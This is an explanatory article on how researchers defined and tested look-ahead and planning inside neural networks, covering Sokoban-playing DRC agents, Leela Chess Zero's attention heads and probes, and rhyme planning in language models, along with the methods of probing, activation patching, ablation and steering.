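# How look-ahead was defined and tested in chess, Sokoban and rhyme-writing networks

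## What look-ahead means and how it can be tested inside a network

In research on neural networks, look-ahead means using a representation of a future move or word to choose the present one. A chess player looks ahead when giving up a knight to force checkmate two moves later, and so does a poet who picks the rhyme word first and then writes a line that can end in it. Between 2019 and 2026, several research groups tested whether neural networks do something similar internally without being programmed to. They studied the chess network Leela Chess Zero, agents that play Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them), and language models that write rhyming couplets.

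Suppose a network takes in a chess position and outputs a knight sacrifice that wins the game. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes during it are its activations. Those activations may have represented the coming checkmate and led the network to output the sacrifice. But training may instead have given the network many rules of thumb about the current position, one of which favours sacrifices like this one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the knight fork as an example. A knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could favour such moves from their geometry alone. Both explanations are also possible when a network outputs a box push that keeps a puzzle solvable or a line of verse that ends on its rhyme.

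### Four claims of rising strength

"The network plans" can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. A researcher can decode future actions from the activations.
2. The decoded content causes the present choice. This is look-ahead.
3. The network generates several possible futures, evaluates them and chooses among them. This is search.
4. A general algorithm does the comparing, so that it also works on problems unlike those in training.

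Decoding a network's future outputs from its activations is, on its own, weak evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe two hypothetical language models, one that always outputs the same word and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Someone with access to either model's activations could probably predict many of its future outputs, but neither task requires planning. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that a definition of planning should make causal claims that an experiment can check.

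Look-ahead also requires much less than search. A network might represent only the continuation that its training makes most likely, and that continuation might influence the present move without the network ever weighing an alternative. Jenner and colleagues state that they tested for look-ahead along a single line of play, and did not test whether the network compares lines. Even a network that does compare alternatives might do so in a way that works only for the layouts it was trained on. To show that it uses a general algorithm, a researcher would have to test it on unfamiliar problems or work out from its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, how it makes the comparison.

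### What a study has to fix

None of the four claims refers to anything researchers can measure directly. Each study therefore needs an operational definition, a set of testable conditions that stands in for the concept of planning. Signatures follow from the definition and are the effects researchers expect to observe if the network plans. Writing the definition involves three choices.

A test for look-ahead depends on what counts as a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) treats plans as sequences of potential future actions, but this leaves open what form a plan takes. In Sokoban it could be a list of moves in order (left, left, up) or a map that marks, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it. A network might hold only the map, and a test for the list would miss it. For a line of verse,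 the plan might be a particular word or only a sound.

A study must also decide where in the network to look, since even a modest network computes too many activations to inspect one by one. Bush and colleagues assumed that their agent stores information about each square at the matching place in its internal state, and that it encodes this information linearly, so a weighted sum can recover it. They note that neither assumption will suit every network.

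Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the chess network looks ahead in every position. Human players also judge many positions without calculating. They therefore tested the network on positions that are hard to judge by rule of thumb. Selecting inputs this way makes look-ahead easier to find, but the finding covers only the selected positions.

All three choices matter most when a test fails. A negative result may mean the network does not plan, or that it plans in a form, at a place or on inputs the study left out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding that a network does not encode a property just because an attempt to decode it did poorly.

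### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

The studies share four tools, which a hypothetical network that steers a delivery van can illustrate. The network's input includes a map that shows whether a drawbridge is up or down, and at each junction it outputs "left" or "right". At one junction, the left road is shorter but crosses the drawbridge two turns later.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. For the van, a researcher records the activations at a thousand junctions and labels each record by whether the van crossed a bridge two turns later. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the records and tests it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

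If the probe is right 95% of the time, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. The network may have already chosen "left" because the left road is wider, and the probe may be inferring the crossing from that choice. In that case, the crossing did not influence the choice. Barez and colleagues also mention "leftover" information, which earlier processing leaves in the activations and later processing never uses. In experiments with artificial data, Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that networks encode properties incidentally, and that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. In a recent study of rhyming, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that most of the language models they tested carried a decodable rhyme at a position where it had almost no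 causal effect.

The probe itself can also mislead, because a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with baselines. In one baseline, they train the probe on random labels. If it scores 90% on those and 95% on the real ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity to memorise. In another, they train the same probe on the raw input to measure how well it performs without the network.

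Activation patching tests for causes. The researcher replaces part of the activations from one input with the corresponding part from another input, lets the forward pass continue, and measures the change in the output. For the van, one run has the bridge down and the network gives "left" a probability of 90%. A second run differs only in that the bridge is up. The researcher then repeats the first run with a few activations from the second. If the probability of "left" collapses, those activations carried information about the bridge that the rest of the network used. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a part $S$ on an input $x$ is

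$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the replacement activations and $M$ is a score that the researcher computes from the output, such as the log odds of the right answer.

If the researcher had taken the second input from a different town, nearly every activation would differ, and the patch would reveal nothing specific about the bridge. Jenner and colleagues make the same point about chess positions. Even with a well-matched input, a network with the fixed rule "turn right when the bridge is up" would react to the patch in the same way as one that represents its own later crossing. Patching shows that some information matters, but the researcher still has to argue that it concerns a future action.

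Ablation removes a component by setting its activations to zero or, in some studies, to their average value. If zeroing a few units in the van's network makes the van drive up to raised bridges but otherwise behave normally, then avoiding raised bridges depends on those units. If the van drives badly everywhere, the ablation has merely damaged the network. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with that of ablating random components of the same size, and checking unrelated behaviour. An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

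Steering adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it, to strengthen or weaken what that direction represents. One candidate direction is the list of weights $w$ that a trained linear probe uses for one of its answers. The researcher changes the activations $g$ to $g + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example, the researcher subtracts the direction for "will cross the bridge" while the bridge is down. If the van now takes the long road and follows it to the end, the direction can control the route. Bush and colleagues compare such interventions with random directions of similar size, since a large enough change in any direction may disturb behaviour. They also warn that too strong an intervention takes the activations outside their usual range. A direction that can control the route under intervention may not be the one that normally does, so steering works best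 alongside ablation or patching.

To express the size of such effects, Jenner and colleagues use log odds. If a network gives a move the probability $p$, the odds of the move are $p/(1-p)$, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. If its log odds drop by 1.5, its odds fall to $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.223$ and its probability to $0.223/1.223$, or about 18%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to about 67%, and from 99% to about 96%. The measure suits these networks because they compute a raw score for each option, called a logit, and then convert the scores into probabilities. Lowering one option's logit by 1.5 always lowers its log odds by exactly 1.5. Whether this would change the network's choice of move depends on the move's initial probability.

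### Three kinds of network

The chess network is a transformer, an architecture that keeps a separate list of activations for each position in its input and updates all the lists layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from one position to another. In most transformers, a position holds a piece of text. In the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, each of the 64 positions stands for a square of the board, and information can flow between any two squares in either direction. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It scores each possible move from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The network chooses a move in a single forward pass, with no separate step for each later move, but researchers can look for signs of later moves in the activations at the squares those moves involve.

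The Sokoban player is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this design as the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, agent. Its state has the same layout as the puzzle. The agent that Bush and colleagues examined plays on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, and each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Each update mixes the numbers at one square with those at neighbouring squares. The agent updates its state three times before each action, so a researcher can decode the state after every update and check whether a supposed plan grows or changes. The researcher can also hold the agent still for a few time steps, known as thinking steps, to see what the extra computation does.

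A language model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, in each forward pass. That token joins the input for the next pass, and every position can draw only on the positions before it. In a couplet, the rhyme word of the second line may come eight or ten tokens after the line begins. A plan for that word would have to form during a pass that outputs some other word, and then affect later passes. Alternatively, the model could improvise, writing the line without planning its rhyme word and picking one when it reaches the end. Both methods can produce a good couplet, and text has no board or grid to suggest where a plan might be located.

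### Planning with an explicit model

Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents through rewards, define planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. A model is anything the agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. A conventional chess program fits this definition because it tries out moves on an internal board, scores the resulting positions and uses those scores to choose its current move. The game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero do this with Monte Carlo tree search, using the known rules of the game in AlphaZero and a learned model in MuZero. In all these systems, a programmer can identify the model and the part that does the searching.

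Taken literally, the textbook definition would rule out planning in the networks described above before any experiment began, because none of them has an explicit model or search procedure. The DRC agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of Sokoban nor a search procedure. If training produced anything like a model, it is somewhere in the weights, unlabelled. The complete Leela engine does run a tree search, but Jenner and colleagues removed it to study the network alone, which also removed everything the textbook would call planning. For a language model, it is not even obvious what the environment would be, since the text changes only as the model writes it.

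Bush and colleagues use a looser definition of planning that does not require an explicit model. The agent only has to predict and evaluate the consequences of its actions by some means. They argue that this stays close to older usage. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

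Guez and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2019, that many definitions emphasise the mechanism of explicit look-ahead over its effect, which is foresight. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied resembles this case, because it learned from the results of tree searches run by an earlier model. Such a network might have learned a search procedure of its own, or a very large collection of patterns that usually yields the same moves. Guez and colleagues chose a definition that does not depend on which of these the network learned, and measured planning by the agent's behaviour.

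## 2019: planning defined by behaviour in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time around a walled warehouse and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there. A box against the outer wall can only slide along that wall, so the level is lost unless there is a free target along it. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may also block the only corridor to the remaining targets, possibly dozens of moves before the player needs to use it.

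Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that these irreversible moves force a human player to plan, and expected artificial agents to benefit from simulating moves internally. Their program generated a new level for every game, and fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats, so an agent could not rely on memorised solutions. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so in practice no known method solves every level quickly as the boards grow. That result reveals little about how hard the small boards in these studies are. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released *boxoban levels*, a collection in which every level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, which leaves 8 by 8 squares for play.

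In 2017, Weber and colleagues built the imagination-augmented agent, or I2A, which had a learned model of Sokoban. Before each move, it simulated one possible future for every available action, five steps deep, and passed the results to the network that chose the move. It solved 85% of levels, while a standard model-free network solved less than 60% and an enlarged version solved 70%, so explicit simulation seemed necessary. In 2019, Guez and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included several of the same researchers, reported that a model-free network could do better than the I2A.

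### How the DRC agent works

At each time step the DRC agent receives a picture of the board. A few convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every location, turn the picture into a 10 by 10 grid with 32 numbers per square.

The grid then enters a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory and three learned gates, which control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much to output. In simplified notation, one update is

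$$c_{\text{new}} = k \odot c_{\text{old}} + w \odot u, \qquad h = r \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

where $c$ is the memory, $u$ the proposed new content, $h$ the output, and $k$, $w$ and $r$ the keep, write and output gates. The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the memory has its own gate value. In a ConvLSTM, the gates at each square of the board-shaped memory depend on that square and its immediate neighbours.

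The designers could vary the number of layers $D$ and the number of updates per action $N$, and wrote the result as DRC($D$, $N$). The version that did best in most tests was DRC(3,3). If $i_t$ is the encoded picture and $f_\theta$ one pass through all three layers, the state at time $t$ is

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

This gives nine layer updates in sequence before each action. The three passes use the same weights, so repeating them adds computation without making the network larger. Because the state carries over between time steps, the network can continue an unfinished computation. Two smaller additions help information travel. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer on the next pass. Each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board, because local filters alone would need many updates to carry a signal across it.

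A final small network turns the result into a probability for each action and an estimate $v_t$ of the reward still to come. Training adjusts the weights in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took and $g_t$ is the reward that followed. Actions that earn more than the estimate become more likely. Nothing in this procedure asks the network to predict the next board.

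Sokoban training rewards foresight. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and training discounts rewards by 3% per step. A finish 50 steps away is therefore worth $10 \times 0.97^{50}$, or about 2.2 points. An agent that takes 1 point now but makes the level unsolvable loses more than it gains. Training can favour moves that avoid such traps, whether or not the network finds those moves by planning.

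### The case for judging by behaviour

Guez and colleagues called their approach behaviourist and defended it by imagining a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. A later chess network is a partial example. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. The transformer does not search, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Its imitation was not near-perfect, since in a tournament among engines it rated about 2300 and the Stockfish version used to train it rated about 2700.

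This example also shows a difficulty in the argument, because the kind of network meant to illustrate why behaviour is enough could fail two of Guez and colleagues' three behavioural tests. They said that a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. The chess transformer handles positions it has never seen, but it needed billions of examples. It also does a fixed amount of computation for each move it evaluates, so there is no obvious way to give it more time.

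*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, also from 2019, took the opposite position on the closely related concept of an optimizer, which it defines by the algorithm a system runs rather than by its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a way to do so was done by its designer. Which position is better depends on what the definition is for. Behaviour can be enough for someone who wants an agent that solves puzzles, but someone who wants to know what the agent will do in untested situations has reason to care whether it compares outcomes or follows habits that happen to work on the test levels.

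### Generalisation to new layouts

The intuition behind this property is that a simple network will have difficulty evaluating every possible layout, whereas a planner can work out the consequences in whichever layout it is given. Guez and colleagues trained several networks on the 900,000 levels of the "unfiltered" set, the easiest of three, and tested them on levels not used in training.

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
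|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Very deep convolutional network, no memory between moves | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network, no memory between moves | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Recurrent, with a memory that has no board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
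| VIN | Layers that mirror a classical planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The DRC agent learned much faster than the others and left a quarter as many levels unsolved as the ResNet, which had about 25 times as many weights. It also generalised to levels unlike those in training. When it was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1) and 34% for the I2A in the 2017 experiments.

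The table is weaker evidence about planning than about architecture. The I2A scored below its original 90%, which Guez and colleagues attribute to differences in training. They used a fixed set of levels and trained the I2A's model alongside the agent instead of beforehand. The VIN had only about 63,000 weights, against 2 million for the DRC agent. A plain convolutional network solved 92% of the test levels, so either that network plans too, or most unfiltered levels can be solved without planning. Either way, a high score does not identify the DRC agent as the one that plans, though its small drop in performance with seven boxes is harder to explain by easy levels.

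### Learning from little data

A model of the rules is usually easier to learn than the value of every position, so a planner should need fewer examples. To test this, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 distinct levels and compared their performance on the training levels and on new ones. With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1). This surprised them, since one would expect a larger network to memorise more. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on. They thought this was probably because a varied set includes some easy levels, from which an agent can progress to harder ones.

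"Little data" here means few distinct levels, though the agents still played each one many times. Both networks in the comparison were DRCs, so it does not show that either learns as efficiently as an agent with an explicit model. A further experiment suggests an explanation that does not involve planning. When both networks learned by copying an expert's moves, without rewards, DRC(3,3) again generalised better, even though the two made similar numbers of errors in training. Guez and colleagues linked this to findings that generalisation depends on a network's architecture and on the nature of the data.

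### Extra thinking time

The thinking-time experiment comes closest to testing for a planning process. Guez and colleagues gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, during which the board did not change and the agents received no new information. Across five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, the share of levels solved rose by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM agent did not improve, so extra steps do not help every recurrent network.

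DRC(3,3) already solved 99% of the unfiltered levels, which left little room for improvement. Guez and colleagues made the medium set by generating new levels and keeping those that a small DRC agent failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped at every step. An agent that cannot carry a computation from one step to the next therefore tends to fail these levels. This makes them useful for detecting a benefit from longer computation, but a poor guide to how often the agent needs it.

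Guez and colleagues also did not say how large the benefit from extra thinking time has to be. When Bush and colleagues later gave other DRC agents five thinking steps, DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one update per action, solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine updates per action, solved an additional 0.8%. Bush and colleagues counted both gains as behavioural evidence of planning. Without a threshold, it seems that any gain above zero would count.

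An explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels, but took much longer. A DRC(9,1) agent trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes. A tree search that used a small DRC network to suggest moves solved 94% in ten hours.

### Could good heuristics do the same?

Heuristics could plausibly produce all three results. A rule such as "never push a box against an outer wall that has no target" applies to any layout. A convolutional network that learns such a rule at one square can apply it at every square, which would help it generalise and learn from few levels.

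A network could benefit from thinking time without representing any future actions. Suppose it only works out which squares the player can reach. It could start from the player's square and repeatedly apply one local rule, marking every free square next to a marked one. With nine layer updates per action, this map of reachable squares would grow by roughly nine squares at a time, so on a winding level it would still be incomplete when the agent made its first push. A few idle steps would let the network finish the map and avoid some mistakes. Nobody has shown that the DRC agent works like this, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

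Neuroscientists had already used behaviour as evidence of planning. In a common test, a subject chooses A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials it is the other way round, and each state pays a reward with a probability that drifts over time. Suppose A leads to *b*, and *b* pays. A subject who understands the task should now switch to B, the usual route to *b*, while one who repeats what paid off will choose A again. Researchers therefore took switching after such trials as a sign of planning. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated an agent that learned fixed habits by trial and error, such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B". On a simplified version of the task, it showed the same pattern as a planner and earned more than simpler habit learners did. Sokoban is far more complex, so habits would have to be much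 better to succeed there, but there are also far more possible habits to rule out.

The three properties support the claim that the DRC agent learned a strategy that works on new levels and continues to improve with computation. Guez and colleagues went somewhat further, concluding that their results suggest the networks "learn an algorithm for approximate planning that is tailored to the domain". This is a claim about the networks' inner workings, which they had declined to use in defining planning and had not examined. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, later objected that the 2019 claim of planning was never made precise, and traced the gain from thinking time to the agent's tendency to pace around while its plan improves.

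Bush and colleagues treated the behaviour as only partial evidence that the DRC agent plans, but it made the agent an obvious choice for studying internally. The 2019 definition does not mention representations, so they had to decide for themselves what a plan would look like inside the network. They trained probes to read, square by square, the directions in which the agent would later move and push boxes.

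## 2024: the look-ahead hypothesis tested in Leela Chess Zero

Guez and colleagues had judged planning by how well an agent played. Jenner and colleagues judged look-ahead by what happens inside the network.

Leela plays well enough to make look-ahead plausible. A program that runs a slightly smaller Leela network without tree search has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess website Lichess. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Heuristics might still account for this strength, so evidence of look-ahead had to come from the network's activations.

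### Where a future move might be stored

A network could represent a future move anywhere in its activations. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela does so on the move's source square, where the piece starts, and its target square, where it lands. They based this on Leela's architecture, which scores each possible current move from those two squares alone. Whatever the network has computed about the move must therefore reach them by the last layer. They supposed that something similar holds for future moves in earlier layers.

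One of the paper's puzzles illustrates this prediction. White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the king on h8. The white queen stops the king from moving to g8, so Black has to take the knight with a pawn. That pawn had been shielding the king along the h-file, a column at the edge of the board. White then checkmates by moving the rook from d4 to h4.

Chess players usually count one turn by each side as a single move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn separately, so the knight sacrifice is the 1st move, the pawn's capture of the knight is the 2nd and the rook's checkmate is the 3rd. These moves form the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. The target square is g6 for the 1st and 2nd moves and h4 for the 3rd.

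The knight's move itself involves neither h4 nor d4. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, and stores future moves where Jenner and colleagues guessed, the activations at one or both of those squares should contain information the network needs to choose knight to g6.

### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had extracted automatically from human games. Each puzzle begins with a position in which only one move wins, and comes with a principal variation of at least three moves. They then used Leela and a much weaker chess network, Little Demon 2, to decide which puzzles to keep. Little Demon 2 has about 390,000 weights, less than 1% as many as Leela.

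Jenner and colleagues discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any move the winning side has to find. This removes positions that a small set of heuristics can solve. In the example, the weak network must give no more than 10% to the knight sacrifice and, after the pawn's capture, no more than 10% to the checkmating rook move. The researchers preferred this measure of difficulty for a neural network to Lichess's ratings, which are based on human attempts.

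They also discarded a puzzle if Leela gave any of the winning side's moves a probability below 50%. This removes the puzzles Leela fails, where it is hard to know which future move to look for inside the network. The correct continuation is the obvious candidate when Leela solves a puzzle, but when it fails, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Jenner and colleagues had also claimed that there was no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in a puzzle it failed. They dropped that claim from the conference version, where they wrote only that it would be unclear which line to look for.

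Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, which removed positions where the opponent had several reasonable replies. Erik Jenner, who led the project, explained in a podcast interview, Filan's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that if the opponent has two good replies, the player's next move depends on which one the opponent picks, so there is no single future move to look for. The rule made the experiments possible, but it also removed many of the positions where comparing different lines would be most useful.

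About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others were removed because the weak network solved them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601 puzzles, notes that none of these rules requires any sign of look-ahead. The rules select for difficulty, and Leela could be stronger than the weak network for other reasons, such as having learned more patterns.

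The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, as they do on g6 in the example, from 47% to 83%. Jenner and colleagues attribute the increase to sacrifices, which the weak network may find especially difficult.

### Altered boards that only the strong network reacts to

Activation patching needs a second input that closely resembles the first. Leela originally received the last eight board positions, and inventing a plausible altered history for every puzzle would have been difficult. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further to use only the current board. The adjusted network played as well as the original.

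For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards, each with a single change from the original: an extra pawn, a missing pawn, or another piece on a different square. They kept an altered board only if it met three conditions.

- Leela's probability for the original best move had to fall below 10%. If the move were still good, patching would have nothing to reveal.
- The weak network's log odds for the same move could fall by at most 0.2, which would take a probability of 10% to about 8%. This excludes obvious changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.
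- Leela's estimate of the player's prospects, its probability of a win minus its probability of a loss, could rise by at most 0.1. This excludes boards on which the old move is worse only by comparison, for example because the opponent's queen is now there for the taking.

Among the boards that passed, the researchers chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least. In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there blocks the rook's check from h4 to the king on h8, so the knight sacrifice no longer leads to mate. The weak network's output hardly changes, while Leela's output shifts away from knight to g6.

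This procedure focuses the experiments on whatever lets Leela solve puzzles that the weak network fails. Jenner and colleagues reasoned that a change like the one on h6 should affect look-ahead but mostly not affect shallow heuristics. It could also affect a more elaborate heuristic, so the choice of boards makes look-ahead a more likely explanation but doesn't rule out others.

### The target square of the 3rd move

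Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

In the example, the most important square changes from h6 in an early layer to h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The architecture explains why h6 and g6 matter, but it doesn't require h4 to matter. The two boards differ only at h6, so the difference can only be there at first, and at the end Leela computes the score of knight to g6 partly from the activations at g6.

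The averages over all the puzzles show the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. With this many puzzles, the statistical uncertainty is small (±0.04 and ±0.01, respectively).

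This is a demanding test because, in every position, it compares one square, chosen in advance from the principal variation, with the strongest of 61 others. If the 3rd move's target mattered only because it was in a busy part of the board, some other busy square should often have matched it. The result does not show what the activations at h4 represent. They might encode "the rook will give mate here" or only "this square is available to a rook", and critics soon argued that a memorised pattern several moves long would need the same information.

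The results gave little support to half of the original guess. Leela seems to store information about moves mainly on their target squares, so d4, where the rook starts, matters much less than h4. Jenner and colleagues did not know why. The squares of the opponent's reply were not especially important either. The researchers suggested that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Alternatively, patching may suppress the opponent's best reply without making the player's first move look worse, since a weaker reply would only help the player.

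### One attention head that links the 3rd move to the 1st

If information about the rook's move is at h4 but is used at g6, an attention head has to copy it there. For each chess position, a head computes an attention entry for every ordered pair of squares, which sets how much the receiving square takes from the sending one. A board of 64 squares has 4,096 such pairs, so each head computes 4,096 entries. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, so its 360 heads compute about 1.5 million entries in a single forward pass.

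Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and found that one, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. Vasil Georgiev, one of the team, had noticed this head during exploratory experiments and conjectured that it carried information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's entry for that pair of squares was the largest of all 4,096.

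To test the conjecture, the team set only that entry to zero. In the example, this stops L12H12 from copying information from h4 to g6. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

This is a remarkably large effect for one number out of 1.5 million. Up to layer 11 the target of the 3rd move is important, and after layer 12 the target of the 1st move dominates, as one would expect if L12H12 helps to transfer the information. But an effect this large appeared in "more than 10% of the puzzles", which leaves a large majority where it was smaller. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they appear, but that they do not appear consistently, and some puzzles show none even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could find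 a reason for each, though Jenner conceded that explanations after the fact might not convince readers.

Leela also estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. For the conference version, the team repeated the patching and ablation experiments using the log odds of a win, with similar results. One additional head, L14H3, was important for this estimate. The agreement is reassuring but not independent evidence, since the network computes both outputs from the same 15 layers.

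### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 carries information from a later move to an earlier one. A network that looks ahead should also work out what a later move would achieve, such as which squares a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention entries in random positions and found heads that seem suited to this. Twenty-two mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. They left out the other pieces, partly because pawns capture differently from how they move and the network seems to handle queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

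They hypothesized that if a rook is going to land on h4, Leela uses the rook heads to compute the effects the rook would have from there. To test this, they blocked all information leaving the 3rd move's target square, except to the moving piece's source square, and only in the heads that match that piece. In the example, this would cut every connection from h4 to squares other than d4 in the 29 rook heads. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but it should have trouble computing that the move gives mate.

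The knight sacrifice illustrates the method but was not part of the experiment. For this test, the team used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, so that there would be later consequences to compute.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect. The drop therefore depends on blocking the right square in the heads for the right kind of piece, so general damage to the network cannot explain it.

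The intervention is much less precise than the one on L12H12, since for a rook it removes around 1,800 attention entries. Jenner and colleagues also note that these heads probably serve many simpler purposes. A rook head presumably helps the network represent what rooks attack in the current position. The random square is therefore an imperfect control, because the square where a strong move will land is more likely to matter already in the current position. If that square holds an enemy piece, for example, the ablation may also remove information about that piece.

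### A probe for the 3rd move

The interventions show that the target square of the 3rd move is important, but they do not show that the network has singled out that move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict it. They modelled the probe on L12H12, which computes its attention entries by comparing the activations at pairs of squares. Given the target $t_1$ of the 1st move, the probe assigns each square $y$ a probability of being the target $t_3$ of the 3rd:

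$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations at the two squares after a given layer, each a list of 768 numbers. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each list to 32 numbers, and the probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total means the two squares match in the way the probe has learned to detect. The term $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe is bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two sets of activations.

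In the example, the probe receives g6 as the target of the first move, compares the activations there with those at every square, and should score h4 highest. A second probe of the same form then predicts the source square, d4. The team trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the remaining 30%.

Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues sometimes describe this figure as the accuracy for the 3rd move and sometimes as the accuracy for its target square. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%. A random network still passes on scrambled information about the board, so this baseline shows that the probe could not have worked out the answer from that information alone. The filter for forced replies also made a high score possible, since no probe could reliably predict a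 move that depends on an undecided reply.

Even with the baseline, the probe may be combining facts that Leela's layers compute about the current position, such as which squares each side controls, into a prediction that the network itself never makes. Jenner acknowledged this weakness to Filan, saying he would be worried about any claim about the network's mechanism that rested on the probe alone. His case for look-ahead depends on the probe and the interventions agreeing.

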